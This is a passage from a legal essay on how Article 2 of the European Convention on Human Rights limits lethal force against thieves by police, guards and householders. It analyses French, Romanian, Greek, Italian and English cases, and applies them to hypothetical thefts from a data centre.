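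The article applies only to the national police and the gendarmerie. *La justification pénale des violences policières*, a paper in a French law journal, describes it as a defence specific to law enforcement. A private guard hired by a data centre therefore has to rely on the general criminal law.

### The presumption that police fire lawfully

In November 2026 the French parliament passed a law that presumes police and gendarmes have used their weapons lawfully. The deputies approved the *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître une présomption de légitime défense* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) in July. The Senate adopted the same text on 20 November (Mollier-Sabet, *La proposition de loi instaurant une présomption de légitime défense*, 2026), by 205 votes to 110 (Messéant, *La présomption d'usage légal des armes n'est pas un « permis de tuer »*, 2026). By 1 December the law was before the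 Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether French laws comply with the constitution (Aulnaycap, *Présomption de légitime défense*, 2026).

Left-wing opponents call the law a licence to kill, which Messéant disputes in her title. A January 2026 government amendment to the bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, would let any contrary evidence rebut the presumption at any time. Under that wording, a prosecutor could still charge an officer in O.G.'s position by producing the measurements of his last two shots.

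But somebody would first have to take those measurements. Roché (2026) argues in *La grande régression* that the presumption will make it harder to establish the truth about police shootings. That is a serious concern under Article 2, because the state would breach its duty to investigate if prosecutors treated the presumption as a reason to skip the ballistic tests or the reconstruction. The presumption would not help France before the Strasbourg court, where the government has to show that the force was absolutely necessary.

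Roché also argues that deaths from police gunfire rose significantly after the 2017 law loosened the rules. A 2023 proposal in the Assemblée nationale to repeal Article L. 435-1 stated that police shot and killed 13 people at the wheel of their vehicles in 2022, and attributed an increase in fatal shots at moving cars to the article. Another document from the Assemblée nationale states that the 2017 law did not lead to a notable rise in the number of shots fired. Deaths could still have risen if a larger share of shots were fatal. According to policinglaw.info, the UN Committee against Torture was concerned in 2025 that the article appeared to have widened police self-defence beyond what is reasonable and contributed to more deaths.

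## France: a burglary suspect who threatened a police officer

In *Toubache*, the danger to the gendarme had passed by the time he fired. In *Affaire Chebab c. France* (2019), a police officer responding to an attempted burglary shot a man who, by the officer's account, was coming at him with a knife. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the shooting did not breach Article 2. It also held that France breached Article 2 by failing to investigate the shooting adequately.

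### The arrest in Thionville

At about 4.30 a.m. on 8 March 2000, a resident of Thionville, in north-eastern France, rang the police and said two men were trying to burgle flats in his building. He said he had noticed someone lifting his shutter from outside, opened it, and found a man hanging from the ledge of his first-floor window. After he shut the window, someone threatened to kill him if he called the police, and something hit the glass.

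Two officers from a dog unit, identified in the judgment as B.S. and A.K., came without truncheons because they expected only to talk to the caller. He pointed out two men on a bench behind the building. The men walked off in different directions, and A.K. caught one. B.S. followed the other, Fouhed Chebab, to an unlit spot where nobody else had a clear view.

According to B.S., Chebab turned to face him with a knife, threatened to stab him and kept advancing, and B.S. backed away until he reached a fence covered in brambles. He said he then drew his pistol, shouted "drop it" twice and, when Chebab tried to stab him, fired once without aiming. Chebab said that his knife had stayed in his pocket and that the officer hit him, tried to force him to the ground while holding the gun, and shot him by accident or out of stress. The bullet entered at the base of Chebab's neck and came out at the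 shoulder, and he survived.

Several pieces of evidence supported B.S.'s account. His colleague heard him shout and saw Chebab moving towards him with an arm stretched out, though the colleague could not see a weapon. A neighbour heard B.S. demand to see both of Chebab's hands just before the shot. Two back-up officers said they saw an open flick knife on the ground, and the Court thought it unlikely that the knife would have been open if it had fallen out of a pocket. Chebab was drunk, and he changed his story about how he had spent the evening and how many times the officer had hit him.

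But the back-up officers' statements were identical except for one paragraph, and the police did not record who seized the knife, or when or where. The duty officer at the station remembered B.S. saying that he had had to draw his gun and that the shot had "gone off", which sounds more like an accident than a decision. The Court did not discuss that remark in its reasons. Chebab was never convicted of threatening B.S., because the French courts threw out the prosecution over the police's procedural errors.

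### The knife and the burglary

The European Court of Human Rights first considered the arrest ground, since B.S. was trying to arrest a man suspected of attempted theft, and then added that B.S. might also have been defending himself. This order is a little confusing, because under *Nachova* an attempted theft could not have justified the shot. The Court relied on the threat when it explained in paragraph 83 why the shot was lawful. An officer with his back to a fence, facing a drunk and aggressive man, could reasonably think he had to use his gun.

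The shot was lawful because of the knife, and the suspected burglary only explains why a police officer was following Chebab in the dark. The man arrested with Chebab said there had been no break-in and that Chebab had climbed up to the window to continue an argument with the tenant. If the police had come only about a noisy argument, the knife would have been just as dangerous to B.S. and the shot just as lawful. If Chebab had certainly been a burglar but had walked away with nothing in his hands, B.S. could not lawfully have shot him.

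The caller's report still had some relevance, because an officer who hears that a suspect has been threatening people has more reason to take a knife seriously. But the report is evidence of danger, and it would have been equally good evidence if the suspect had not been stealing anything.

The Court also noted a reconstruction confirming that the fence left B.S. no way out. If he had had a clear path behind him, it would have been harder to argue that the shot was absolutely necessary, though the Court did not say that officers must always retreat if they can.

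### The missing clothes

The French authorities at first investigated only what Chebab had done. They did not order a ballistics report or examine his clothes, and they opened an investigation into the officer only after Chebab filed a complaint, more than two years later. During that investigation, the clothes turned out to be missing, although the police had sealed them on the day of the shooting. The authorities also could not find the hospital's X-rays from that day, which might have shown whether somebody had broken his collarbone before the shot, as he claimed.

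The clothes mattered because powder marks on them could have shown how far away the gun was. A shot in a scuffle, as Chebab described it, would probably leave different marks from one fired at a man a step or two away. One expert concluded from the lack of powder on the clothes that the gun had been further away than Chebab said. A French court annulled his report, partly because he had never seen the clothes. His replacement said he could not work out the distance or the bullet's path without the clothes. The Court nevertheless described the shot as point-blank when it decided that Article 2 applied.

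The case spent 12 years in the French legal system. The European Court of Human Rights ordered France to pay Chebab €20,000 for his distress and €7,500 for costs, so a state may owe money to a suspect even if its police shot him lawfully.

The two parts of the judgment are hard to reconcile. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2, if the Court cannot establish what happened through the authorities' fault, the government must give a convincing explanation. In *Chebab*, the Court accepted that the authorities had lost essential evidence, but it also counted in France's favour that nobody had proved excessive force beyond reasonable doubt. Chebab could fairly reply that the authorities had lost the evidence he would have used to prove it. The judgment is therefore good authority on what an officer may do when a man comes at him with a knife, but weaker authority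 on how much evidence a government needs to prove that such an attack happened.

### Honest belief and good reasons

The Court asked whether B.S. honestly believed that he had to shoot, not whether Chebab would really have stabbed him. This test comes from *McCann*, and the Court explained it more fully in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016, available on BAILII).

On 22 July 2005, police officers in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian man, on an Underground train because they thought he was a suicide bomber. Prosecutors did not charge any individual officer. Under English law, a person who honestly believes he has to defend himself can rely on that belief even if it was unreasonable. De Menezes's cousin argued that this law had prevented the authorities from properly examining whether the shooting was justified, because under *McCann* an honest belief also had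 to be held for "good reasons".

The Grand Chamber disagreed. It said that it judges the reasons for a belief from the position of the person who fired, not that of a detached observer, and that it does not treat reasonableness as a separate requirement. The main question is whether the belief was honest and genuine, and good reasons help to show that it was. If an officer has no good reasons even from his own point of view, the Court will probably not accept that his belief was honest.

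Once the Court accepts the belief, it then asks whether the amount of force would have been reasonable if the belief had been true. An officer who shoots a burglar in the head cannot justify the shot just by proving that he honestly expected a punch.

The Court remarked that it had never accepted a self-defence claim as honest and then found a violation because the person lacked good reasons. This makes the test more generous than the wording of *McCann* suggests. A nervous officer might sincerely think that every burglar in a hood has a gun, and a test based mainly on sincerity could excuse him. *The Police Are Innocent as Long as* (2018), an article in a Columbia University law review, lists a requirement of "an honest and reasonable belief" as a possible reform. That would be a better rule for firearms officers, because the state chooses and trains them and can expect them not to treat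 a hood as evidence of a gun.

In practice the gap may be small, because investigators will ask the nervous officer what he saw, and a hood would be a weak reason to give. In the de Menezes case, investigators had extensive evidence to examine, including the officers' briefing, the surveillance teams' identification of de Menezes and the order to stop him. The independent police complaints body took statements from nearly 890 people. The Grand Chamber held by 13 votes to four that the United Kingdom had not breached its duty to investigate, according to the press notice *Armani da Silva v. the UK* (2016). The case was strictly about the investigation rather than the shooting, but the Court has since applied the same test to shootings, including in *Chebab*.

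### A jeep in Genoa and a car in Brăila

In *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011), the Court assessed the danger as it appeared to an officer inside a trapped jeep. During protests at the G8 summit in Genoa in July 2001, a jeep belonging to the carabinieri, an Italian police force with military status, stalled against an overturned refuse container. Demonstrators surrounded it, smashed the rear window and threw stones and a fire extinguisher inside. One of them pushed a wooden beam through a side window and injured an officer. Another officer, M.P., who was already unfit for duty, showed his pistol and shouted that he would kill them if they did not leave. Carlo Giuliani then picked up a fire extinguisher and raised it to chest height. M.P. fired twice and killed him.

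The Grand Chamber found that M.P. honestly believed his life and his colleagues' lives were in danger, and that the shots were absolutely necessary in defence of persons. Other carabinieri were near enough to help, but M.P. could not have known that because he was hurt and panicking on the floor of the jeep. He could fire only through a narrow gap between the spare wheel and the roof.

Four dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, objected to this reasoning because M.P. had told prosecutors that he did not aim at anyone and that nobody was in his field of vision when he fired. If so, he cannot have been reacting to Giuliani and the extinguisher. The majority's conclusion can still hold, because the crowd was attacking the jeep anyway, but its account of Giuliani's last movements is then weak evidence of what M.P. believed.

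The Court was much less willing to believe the police in *Pârvu v. Romania* (2022). Sorin Pârvu was waiting at a red light in Brăila in September 2009 when two unmarked vehicles boxed him in and armed plainclothes police officers jumped out. They had mistaken him for a fugitive wanted for murder and robbery. His passenger said that Pârvu thought a gang was attacking them and tried to reverse away. Officers fired a warning shot and four shots at the tyres. The head of the operation, D.G., then opened a rear door and shot Pârvu in the head.

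Romanian prosecutors closed the case against D.G. five times. They first called the shot an accident, then an act in defence of his colleagues, and finally both. A Romanian court reconciled the two explanations by finding that D.G. had cocked his pistol in self-defence and then fired it unintentionally when the car door hit his elbow.

The European Court of Human Rights did not accept either explanation. The car had stopped by the time of the fatal shot, and the officers in its path had already avoided it. Investigators had never asked a neurologist whether a knock to the elbow could make someone pull the trigger, although Romanian courts had told them to. The Court therefore doubted that D.G. had honestly believed his colleagues were in danger.

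Both France and Romania had investigated badly, but only Romania lost over the shooting itself. One difference is that B.S. kept to his main account and other witnesses partly confirmed it, while the official explanation for Pârvu's death kept changing. Romania had also planned its operation, whereas France had not. An officer who shoots a thief is therefore in a much better position if he can say exactly what he saw and thought, and if his account matches the measured distances.

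### Stepping into the thieves' path

Suppose thieves are about to drive out of a data centre with a van full of servers, and nobody is in their way. A guard steps in front of the van and holds up his hand. The driver accelerates, and the guard shoots him. The guard was in danger when he fired, but only because he had stepped in front of the van.

The Court has little case law on this. The closest case is *Affaire Ghaoui c. France* (2025). One night in April 2009, three police officers in Tours decided to check two men who were behaving suspiciously in a car park. One of them, Ryad Ghaoui, had more than €125,000 of drug money in a bag. He got into his Audi and started the engine. An officer, R., walked in front of the car to reach the driver's side and signalled to him to stop. Ghaoui drove towards him, and R.'s colleague B. fired twice. One bullet left Ghaoui paraplegic. The car hit R. and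 slightly injured his leg.

Ghaoui argued that the police could have blocked the exit or parked their own car in front of his, but the Court found no violation because B. had reacted in the heat of the moment to what he sincerely saw as a danger to his colleague's life. A French appeal court had found that the parked cars prevented Ghaoui from turning away immediately. According to an expert, the Audi needed at least about 2.1 seconds to cover five metres. R., who had been four or five metres away, tried to get clear, but the car still hit him.

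*Ghaoui* suggests that an officer does not lose the protection of Article 2 merely because he, or the colleague he is defending, walked in front of a car. This seems right, since a driver who accelerates at someone is choosing to use violence, and police officers often have to approach people who may attack them. But R. was walking round the car to speak to the driver, not standing in the road to stop it, so the case does not settle whether the same applies to a guard who deliberately blocks a car.

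If stepping in front of a van always made it lawful to shoot the driver, a guard could get round the absence of property from Article 2 by standing in the right place. Three existing rules probably prevent this, although the Court has not yet put them together in a case about a guard and a thief:

- The shot must be absolutely necessary. If the guard has time to step out of the way again, he should do that instead of shooting.
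- He must be shooting to protect himself. If he stepped out to give himself an excuse to shoot, his real purpose was to keep the servers.
- The authorities must not be careless in how they plan and run an operation. If police commanders tell officers to block vans with their bodies, the state may be in breach even if the officer who fires had no choice by then.

The planning rule has the most support. In *Pârvu*, the Court criticised the police for relying on a poor identification, possibly not being recognisable as police, and having no ambulance ready. In *Trévalec*, a Belgian case from 2011, a special police unit shot a journalist because nobody had told them he had permission to be there. According to a summary published by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the authorities' lack of vigilance was the "essential cause" of the mistaken shooting. The Court therefore held that the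 force had not been absolutely necessary. The danger in that case was imaginary, but the same reasoning could apply to a real danger that the authorities carelessly created.

The rule is weaker when an officer has only seconds to decide. In *Chebab*, the Court made allowance because the police had to react without preparation and B.S. worked with dogs rather than in the anti-crime squad. The Court will probably make similar allowance for a single officer who chooses a bad place to stand.

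### A thief with a crowbar

An armed police officer answers an alarm at a data centre and finds a man stealing servers.

At 3.10, the man is ten metres away, using a crowbar to lever a server out of a rack. He is committing a crime and holding something that could kill, but he is using it on the rack. The officer may use ordinary force to arrest him but may not shoot.

At 3.11, the man turns round with the crowbar hanging at his side. The officer shouts at him to drop it, but he does not. The officer now has good reason to draw his pistol and keep his distance, but shooting would still be unlawful, because the man has not threatened anyone and failing to obey is not itself a threat.

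At 3.12, the man runs at the officer and raises the crowbar to strike his head. The officer, whose back is against a row of racks, may shoot for the same reason that B.S. could. If the crowbar turns out to be a length of plastic pipe, he may still have been entitled to shoot if he honestly took it for metal. His case would be weaker if he had an open door behind him and time to go through it.

A second later, the man drops the crowbar and lifts his hands. The danger is over, so the officer has to stop shooting. A court would probably excuse a second bullet that left the gun before the officer could react. In *Ghaoui*, the French courts treated two shots fired within a few tenths of a second as one response. A shot fired after the officer saw the empty hands would be unlawful, even though the man had tried to kill him a moment earlier.

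At 3.13, the man grabs a bag of hard drives and runs for the exit. He is now suspected of a violent offence, but he is unarmed and running away, and nothing suggests that he will hurt anyone outside. The officer can chase him, radio a description and send colleagues to the gate, but may not shoot him to get the drives back.

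## Romania, 2005: guarding goods against expected theft

The European Court of Human Rights expects more of police who guard a place that thieves visit every day than of an officer who answers an alarm, because the guards have weeks to prepare and the officer may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot. In *Andreea-Marusia Dumitru c. Roumanie* (2020), an officer sent to protect a train carrying scrap metal shot a 15-year-old girl. The Court held unanimously that Romania had breached Article 2, both by the shooting and by how it investigated the shooting.

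### The goods station in Bucharest

By 2005, groups were stealing metal from trains at a Bucharest goods station almost daily, and children often took part. Teams of four or five police officers had to watch several dozen hectares. In August the interior ministry decided to send more officers, along with hunting guns and rubber ammunition to "intimidate and disperse" the looters.

On the morning of 8 November, police heard that about 90 people of Roma origin were about to steal scrap from a train. Two officers, I.F.C. and M.L.E., went there with hunting guns and took two private security guards along. According to the government, they ordered the group to leave, several people threw stones and metal objects, and I.F.C. fired towards the group to defend himself.

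Andreea-Marusia Dumitru said that she and her mother were taking a short cut home and had climbed over a wagon. She was still on its ladder when a policeman three or four metres away shot her without warning. Her mother said that people threw stones only afterwards, because the police had shot a child.

Surgeons removed ten rubber balls, a piece of the cartridge and part of the girl's liver. She survived with a permanent disability. Article 2 applied because the shot had put her life in danger. The Court did not decide whether the ammunition was correctly described as non-lethal.

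The Court also did not decide whether she was a thief. The train's drivers and the private guards said that she regularly stole there, but in 2012 prosecutors dropped the charge of attempted theft for lack of evidence and fined her about €25 for crossing the tracks. A shot fired into a group can hit anyone in or near it, and the government had to justify this shot regardless of whom it hit.

M.L.E. told prosecutors that the hunting guns worked well against thieves, because anyone the police hit had to go to hospital to have the rubber balls removed. The hospital then told the police, who opened a case for theft. So the police were shooting people partly to find out later who they were. Shooting for that purpose is even harder to justify than the shooting in *Nachova*, where the major fired to stop two men he was chasing.

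### An officer who changed his story

I.F.C. first reported firing once into the air and then once at the group, from 20 to 25 metres away. He later said he had had only one cartridge, and that his superiors had suggested he report a warning shot. At a reconstruction in 2014 he put the distance at about seven metres. A ballistics expert had estimated it at under nine. M.L.E. said the two of them had been sheltering behind a wagon when I.F.C. suddenly left cover and fired.

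The Court was prepared to assume that the officers had faced an unpredictable group, but it doubted that I.F.C. honestly believed he had to shoot. The girl's clothes and the rubber balls might have shown how close he was to her when he fired. The hospital had given the balls to the police, but nobody had sealed them or the clothes, and both had disappeared. The Court rejected the claim of self-defence because accepting it would have let the authorities benefit from their own failures.

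The Court had been more lenient ten months earlier in *Chebab*, where France had also lost the clothes. The most likely reason for the difference is that I.F.C.'s colleague described him leaving a safe place to fire. But the Court did not explain why lost evidence should count so much more heavily against Romania than against France.

### Time to prepare

The Court examined the police's preparation before I.F.C.'s conduct. Senior police knew about the scrap metal thefts, so the attempt on 8 November did not surprise them. Yet nobody had assessed the risks of confronting the thieves or taken charge of the operation, and the station had no surveillance. The Court found that the police's only strategy was to use the hunting guns to hit suspects. It concluded that Romania had not done all it reasonably could to keep lethal force to a minimum, as the planning rule from *McCann* requires.

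The Court had stated the underlying idea more generally in *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017). In 2004, terrorists took a large number of hostages at a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and many died when the security forces intervened. The Court found that Russia had failed to protect the hostages. The Court's guide to Article 2 takes from that judgment the principle that "the more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation is to protect against it". The Court's reasoning in *Dumitru* is much the same.

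The Court accepts that states have to choose how to spend limited money and staff, and it has said repeatedly that the duty to protect life must not impose an impossible burden. Romania's police could argue that they were overwhelmed, since four or five officers cannot control a crowd of 90. But a risk assessment takes few resources, and the ministry, which had found enough to send more officers and guns, could have asked the same officers to do one.

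The Court did not say what a good plan would have contained. At a data centre that thieves have already targeted, it would probably start with locks, barriers and cameras, which delay and identify thieves without anyone shooting them. It would also specify when officers should wait for help instead of confronting a large group, even if the thieves escape with some of the servers. Letting them escape might cost the owner a great deal, but it would not breach Article 2.

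### Rules an officer can use

Romanian law had rules on firearms in 2005. Police could shoot at people who attacked them, usually had to give a warning, and could not shoot at children unless the children were taking part in an armed or group attack that endangered someone. The Court nevertheless held that, apart from the duty to warn, nothing regulated the use of firearms in police operations. This seems a little harsh, given the rule about children. The Court's stronger criticism is that the law gave no guidance on preparing or controlling an operation, which is what the officers at the goods station most needed.

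One of the Romanian statutes also allowed police to use force against anyone who threatened to destroy public or private property, and required a final warning if weapons became necessary. Read literally, the clause seems to let police shoot to save a building. The Court quoted it but did not discuss it, and the government relied on self-defence. *Dumitru* therefore gives no support to police who rely on a similar clause.

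The leading case on firearms rules is *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004). One night in September 1995, Christos Makaratzis drove through a red light near the American embassy in Athens, and police chased him. Officers fired at his car with revolvers, pistols and submachine guns, wounding him in several places. The car had 16 bullet marks, some at an angle that showed the officers had not been aiming only at the tyres.

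The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had good reason to use their guns, because the man they were chasing was endangering everyone around him and they thought he might be armed. It still ruled against Greece, because several officers had joined the chase without telling the control centre, nobody was clearly in command, and the main law on police firearms dated from the German occupation in 1943. A 1991 decree had added only that officers could fire when "absolutely necessary" and after exhausting all less extreme methods.

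That decree closely resembled Article 2, but the Court still found the rules inadequate. It said the police should not be "left in a vacuum", whether in a planned operation or a spontaneous chase. A state therefore cannot meet its duty just by copying the Convention's words into a police manual. Officers guarding a data centre need to know who is in command, who may join in, and what to do when a van drives at the gate, or they will improvise as the police did in Athens.

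### Choosing and training the people with guns

A state may also be responsible for what an armed guard does after leaving his post. In *Sašo Gorgiev v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012), a police reservist, R.D., was on night duty at a police station in Skopje. Between one-hour guard shifts at midnight and 6 a.m., he went to a bar in uniform without telling his superiors. At 3.50 a.m., while drunk, he fired his service gun, apparently by accident, and hit a waiter, Sašo Gorgiev, in the chest from about a metre away. Gorgiev survived with a paralysed arm.

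The Macedonian courts refused to make the interior ministry pay, because R.D. had been acting as a private person. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because R.D. was supposed to be on duty, he looked like a policeman, and the state had given him the gun. The Court accepted that nobody could have predicted what he would do that night. But it said the state needed safeguards against the misuse of service weapons, especially by temporary reservists, and had to choose carefully who could carry them. The government could not show that it had any such safeguards, or that anyone had checked whether R.D. was fit to be armed. The Court awarded Gorgiev €12,000 for his suffering and €3,390 for medical bills.

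If a government called up reservists to guard data centres in an emergency, it would have to screen them before giving them guns and keep track of the guns between shifts. The Bucharest police did neither well. Officers passed the hunting guns to one another at each shift change, and nobody recorded how many cartridges I.F.C. had received. The head of the police office had told his officers to train with the guns, but the Court found no evidence that they had. I.F.C. said that he first fired his gun on the day he shot the girl.

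According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, officers must learn to judge whether firing is absolutely necessary, with proper regard for human life as well as the wording of the rules, so shooting practice alone would not have been enough.

### Weapons that are supposed not to kill

Police who carry only a pistol have few options between giving a verbal warning and firing. The United Nations' principles on firearms therefore encourage states to supply less dangerous weapons, test them carefully and control their use. The Romanian prosecutors counted I.F.C.'s use of rubber ammunition in his favour, although he was also carrying a pistol with live rounds.

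They had a point, since a pistol shot might have killed the girl. But officers who think a weapon is harmless are likely to use it more often and with less care. The Bucharest police used their hunting guns every day where they knew there were children.

France made a similar mistake in October 2014, when gendarmes were guarding a fenced compound, 30 metres square, at the site of a planned dam at Sivens. The builders had originally kept their machinery there. Protesters attacked the gendarmes at night, and one gendarme threw a stun grenade over the fence. It fell between the neck and the rucksack of Rémi Fraisse, a 21-year-old student, and killed him. He had walked into the area of the clashes but had not attacked anyone.

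The European Court of Human Rights' *Décès de Rémi Fraisse lors des opérations de maintien de l'ordre* (2025), a press release on the judgment in *Fraisse and Others v. France*, explains why France lost. The Court accepted that the attacks justified the use of force and that French rules already required force to be necessary and proportionate. But those rules did not help gendarmes choose the right weapon for a particular threat. The Court called the type of grenade used exceptionally dangerous. The gendarme had received no training on the harm it could do, and nobody had forbidden him to throw it in a high arc or told him to keep a safe distance. The lighting was very poor, his loudspeaker was broken, and the civil official who should have overseen the operation was absent. France suspended the grenades two days after Fraisse died and later banned them.

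Nearly all of these faults were foreseeable. There had been violence at the site for weeks, and the authorities had set up the guard because of it. A company or police force that expects trouble at a fence can check the lights and the loudspeaker beforehand.

Some weapons are unsuitable even when the danger is extreme. In the Beslan school siege case, according to the London barristers at Brick Court Chambers, the Court held that lethal force was justified but that the security forces breached Article 2 by using indiscriminate weapons. The Court also told Russia to adopt proper legal rules for such operations. If using indiscriminate weapons against armed terrorists in a school breached Article 2, police can hardly use them against thieves.

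The Court's newest ruling on rubber bullets is *Tsaava and Others v. Georgia* (2025), about a protest outside the parliament in Tbilisi. Police fired about 800 rubber bullets in three to four hours, according to Sakartvelos Ambebi's *Victims of Gavrilov Night Have Won Case in Strasbourg Court’s Grand Chamber*. The Grand Chamber held that the law must at least require police at demonstrations to aim such bullets at particular people and not use them for general crowd control. Firing into a group is just as dangerous in a goods yard, although the case concerned inhuman treatment under Article 3, and protesters have rights of assembly that thieves lack. The Romanian prosecutors had counted it in I.F.C.'s favour that he had not aimed at anyone in particular, but after *Tsaava* this seems to count against him.

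### After the shot

The state must investigate a potentially deadly shooting without waiting for a complaint. On the day of the Bucharest shooting, the police opened a case for attempted theft against the girl, who was in hospital, but none about the man who had shot her. An investigation into the shooting began only when she complained, more than eight months later. In July 2007 the prosecutors noted that nobody had yet identified the shooter, although I.F.C. had reported on the day of the shooting that he had fired.

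The investigators must be independent of the people involved. Dumitru's complaint first went to the police office where I.F.C. worked, which did nothing with it. The case eventually passed to prosecutors at Romania's highest court, who had no ties to the transport police, and the Court accepted that they were independent. The Court also accepted the independence of the French inquiry into Fraisse's death, which two investigating judges led with help from the gendarmerie's own inspectorate. So investigators can apparently come from the same national force as the shooter, at least if judges are in charge and the investigators are not the shooter's immediate colleagues.

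The Court has set no fixed deadline, but investigators have to secure the guns, bullets and clothes, question the witnesses and measure the distances while the evidence still exists. Romania carried out its first test shots almost six years after the event, and by then no expert could say for certain where anyone had stood. In *Makaratzis*, some officers left the scene without giving their names or handing in their guns. A Greek court later acquitted seven of their colleagues, partly because it could not tell whose bullets had hit Makaratzis.

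The Romanian proceedings took more than nine years and three months, which the Court found incompatible with Article 2. It awarded Dumitru €3,270 for costs and €25,000 of the €100,000 she had requested for her suffering, which the authorities' passivity had made worse. The French proceedings lasted more than six years, up to the family's last appeal, and ended without a trial, but the Court found no fault with the investigation. The state has to make a serious attempt to find out what happened and whether the force was justified, but it does not have to secure a conviction.

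A thief's family has the same claim to answers about a killing as any other family. The guide from the European Court of Human Rights lists the participation of the next of kin among the standards for an investigation. The United Nations' principles give people whom the police have shot, or their dependants, access to an independent process. Fraisse's relatives joined the criminal case as parties, asked for further inquiries and appealed to the highest court. The judges refused several of their requests, so a family can take part without controlling the investigation, but the authorities cannot shut it out. The Court's *Article 2*, a list of notable cases, includes one from 2022 in which Azerbaijan had not sufficiently involved the family of a murdered writer. The Court also found the Beslan investigation inadequate, partly because victims and families received limited information.

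Secrecy is likely to cause disputes if someone dies at a data centre, because the owner and the police may both want to keep camera footage and security plans confidential. Romanian police also sought secrecy after they killed Sorin Pârvu in 2009. The investigation lasted 11 years, according to the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian organisation. More than six years into it, a Romanian court found that the police's operational procedures were in a secret document that the prosecutor had not been allowed to see. In *Pârvu v. Romania*, the Court found the investigation ineffective because of delay and a lack of thoroughness. A state may have good reasons not to publish a data centre's security plans, but it should let the prosecutor read them.

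## England and Nice, 2013: force by private persons and hired guards

Two private security guards accompanied the Bucharest police to the goods station where Andreea-Marusia Dumitru was shot. A thief at a data centre will often meet a private guard or an armed owner before the police arrive. Neither the guard nor the owner can breach Article 2 himself, but it limits how far the state's law may excuse him if he kills.

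### How Article 2 reaches a private killing

A state must protect life through effective criminal law and police and courts that enforce it. In *Angelova and Iliev v. Bulgaria* (2007), seven teenagers attacked a young Roma man, who died. Nobody blamed the state for the attack itself, but the Court ruled against Bulgaria because its investigation was slow and ineffective.

The state must also take practical steps if the authorities know, or should know, that someone's life is in danger. In a case about street violence in Odesa in May 2014, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Ukrainian authorities had not done all they reasonably could to prevent the violence, stop it once it began, or rescue people trapped in a fire (*Judgment Vyacheslavova and Others v. Ukraine*, press release, 2025). They had also failed to investigate the violence effectively.

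If a private guard kills a thief, the thief's family can complain in Strasbourg that the law was too lenient, that the police ignored a known danger, or that the investigation was poor. Suppose residents near a data centre tell the police that its guards have started firing at trespassers, and the police do nothing. If the guards later kill someone, the state could be in breach of Article 2 even if its criminal law is adequate.

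### An intruder in a headlock

At about three in the morning on 15 December 2013, Denby Collins, 39, walked through the unlocked front door of a house in England and went upstairs. One of the family chased him down to the living room, where the owner, identified only as B, had fallen asleep in front of the television after drinking heavily. B, a 51-year-old builder who weighed about 98 kilograms, forced Collins to the floor in a headlock. Collins said he was Fred West, the name of a notorious murderer, and had come to see the Queen. He was holding car keys belonging to B's wife, and the police later found her phone in his pocket.

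B held Collins face down for about six minutes. During the emergency call, B shouted that he would kill Collins, and that he would break his neck if the police did not come at once. At least two people in the house said they were worried about Collins, the first about two minutes before the police arrived. When an officer handcuffed Collins, his face was purple and he was not breathing. Paramedics revived him, but more than two years later he was still in a coma.

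Under section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, a jury judges a defendant's force by the circumstances as he believed them to be, and disproportionate force normally cannot count as reasonable. In April 2013, an amendment created an exception for a "householder case", in which the section automatically rules out only "grossly disproportionate" force.

The Crown Prosecution Service took this to mean that B could lawfully use disproportionate force, as long as it was not grossly disproportionate, and decided not to charge him. Collins's father, acting for his son, asked the court to declare the amendment incompatible with Article 2.

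In *Collins v Secretary of State for Justice* (2016), the High Court of Justice held that the prosecutors had misread the amendment. A householder who used grossly disproportionate force has no defence. If the force was not grossly disproportionate, the jury must still decide whether it was reasonable. For example, a householder who could have retreated upstairs but stayed to fight might have used disproportionate force, and the jury could find that force either reasonable or unreasonable.

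The judges did not reopen B's case because the family had dropped its challenge to the decision not to charge him. The correct test might have led to the same result, since the prosecutor had also thought a jury would consider the headlock itself proportionate. But for the last minutes of the restraint, when people in the room were getting worried, he had asked only whether the force was grossly disproportionate.

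### Why the High Court found no breach

The High Court asked whether English criminal law, taken as a whole, effectively deters people from attacking intruders. It held that the state must provide reasonable safeguards but does not have to write its law to minimise every risk. Murder and manslaughter laws apply in the home as elsewhere, and a jury still has to find the householder's force reasonable. The amendment gave juries somewhat more room for judgment, but the court did not think this weakened the deterrent.

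The court also held that Article 2(2), which lists the permitted purposes of force and requires absolute necessity, does not apply to a state's general law on private violence. It added that the Strasbourg court had accepted the English reasonableness test even for police and soldiers, in *McCann* and later cases, so the test must be adequate for householders.

The government argued that states have wide discretion over self-defence law. The court found this argument strong but did not rely on it, because nobody had produced evidence on whether European laws on householders were converging. If most states came to agree on a stricter rule, the European Court of Human Rights might allow the others less discretion.

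The result seems right, but parts of the reasoning are overstated. The High Court relied on *Makaratzis* for the view that the Strasbourg Court does not test a state's legal framework against Article 2(2). But in *Nachova* the Strasbourg Court condemned a Bulgarian regulation because it let military police shoot people who posed no danger, which is very close to such a test. That regulation governed state agents, so the High Court may still be right about private persons. Even so, a law that let householders kill to protect a television would almost certainly breach Article 2(1).

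Collins and Ashworth (2016), in *Householders, Self-Defence and the Right to Life*, object that the High Court obscured the question of proportionality by treating it as part of a general inquiry into what is reasonable. They wanted the court to start from Article 2's protection of both the householder's life and the intruder's, and to state that how much force is acceptable depends partly on the threat the intruder poses. This is a fair criticism, because a jury told only to decide what is "reasonable" gets little help in deciding whether the theft of a phone justifies holding someone in a headlock for six minutes.

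### Must private self-defence meet the Convention's test?

Long before the householder amendment, scholars disagreed about the English self-defence rule that later mattered in the de Menezes case. Under that rule, an honest belief in an attack can excuse a defendant even if the belief was unreasonable, unless he was mistaken because he was drunk. Leverick (2002), in *Is English self-defence law incompatible with Article 2 of the ECHR?*, concludes that the rule is incompatible with the right to life. She argues that the Strasbourg court missed a chance to say so in *Caraher*, the case about a shooting at a roadblock, because it misunderstood English law. Sir John Smith, the professor who had criticised the *Kelly* decision, disputed her view in the same journal that year.

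The case for Leverick's view starts from *McCann*, where the Court said that an honest belief must be held "for good reasons". If the law acquits people who kill because of an honest but unreasonable belief, it does little to protect those they mistake for attackers. Against this, a murder conviction is harsh for someone who truly thought he was about to die. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence in England, and English law has no lesser verdict for a person who uses excessive force in self-defence. A householder woken at night also lacks the training that a state can give its police.

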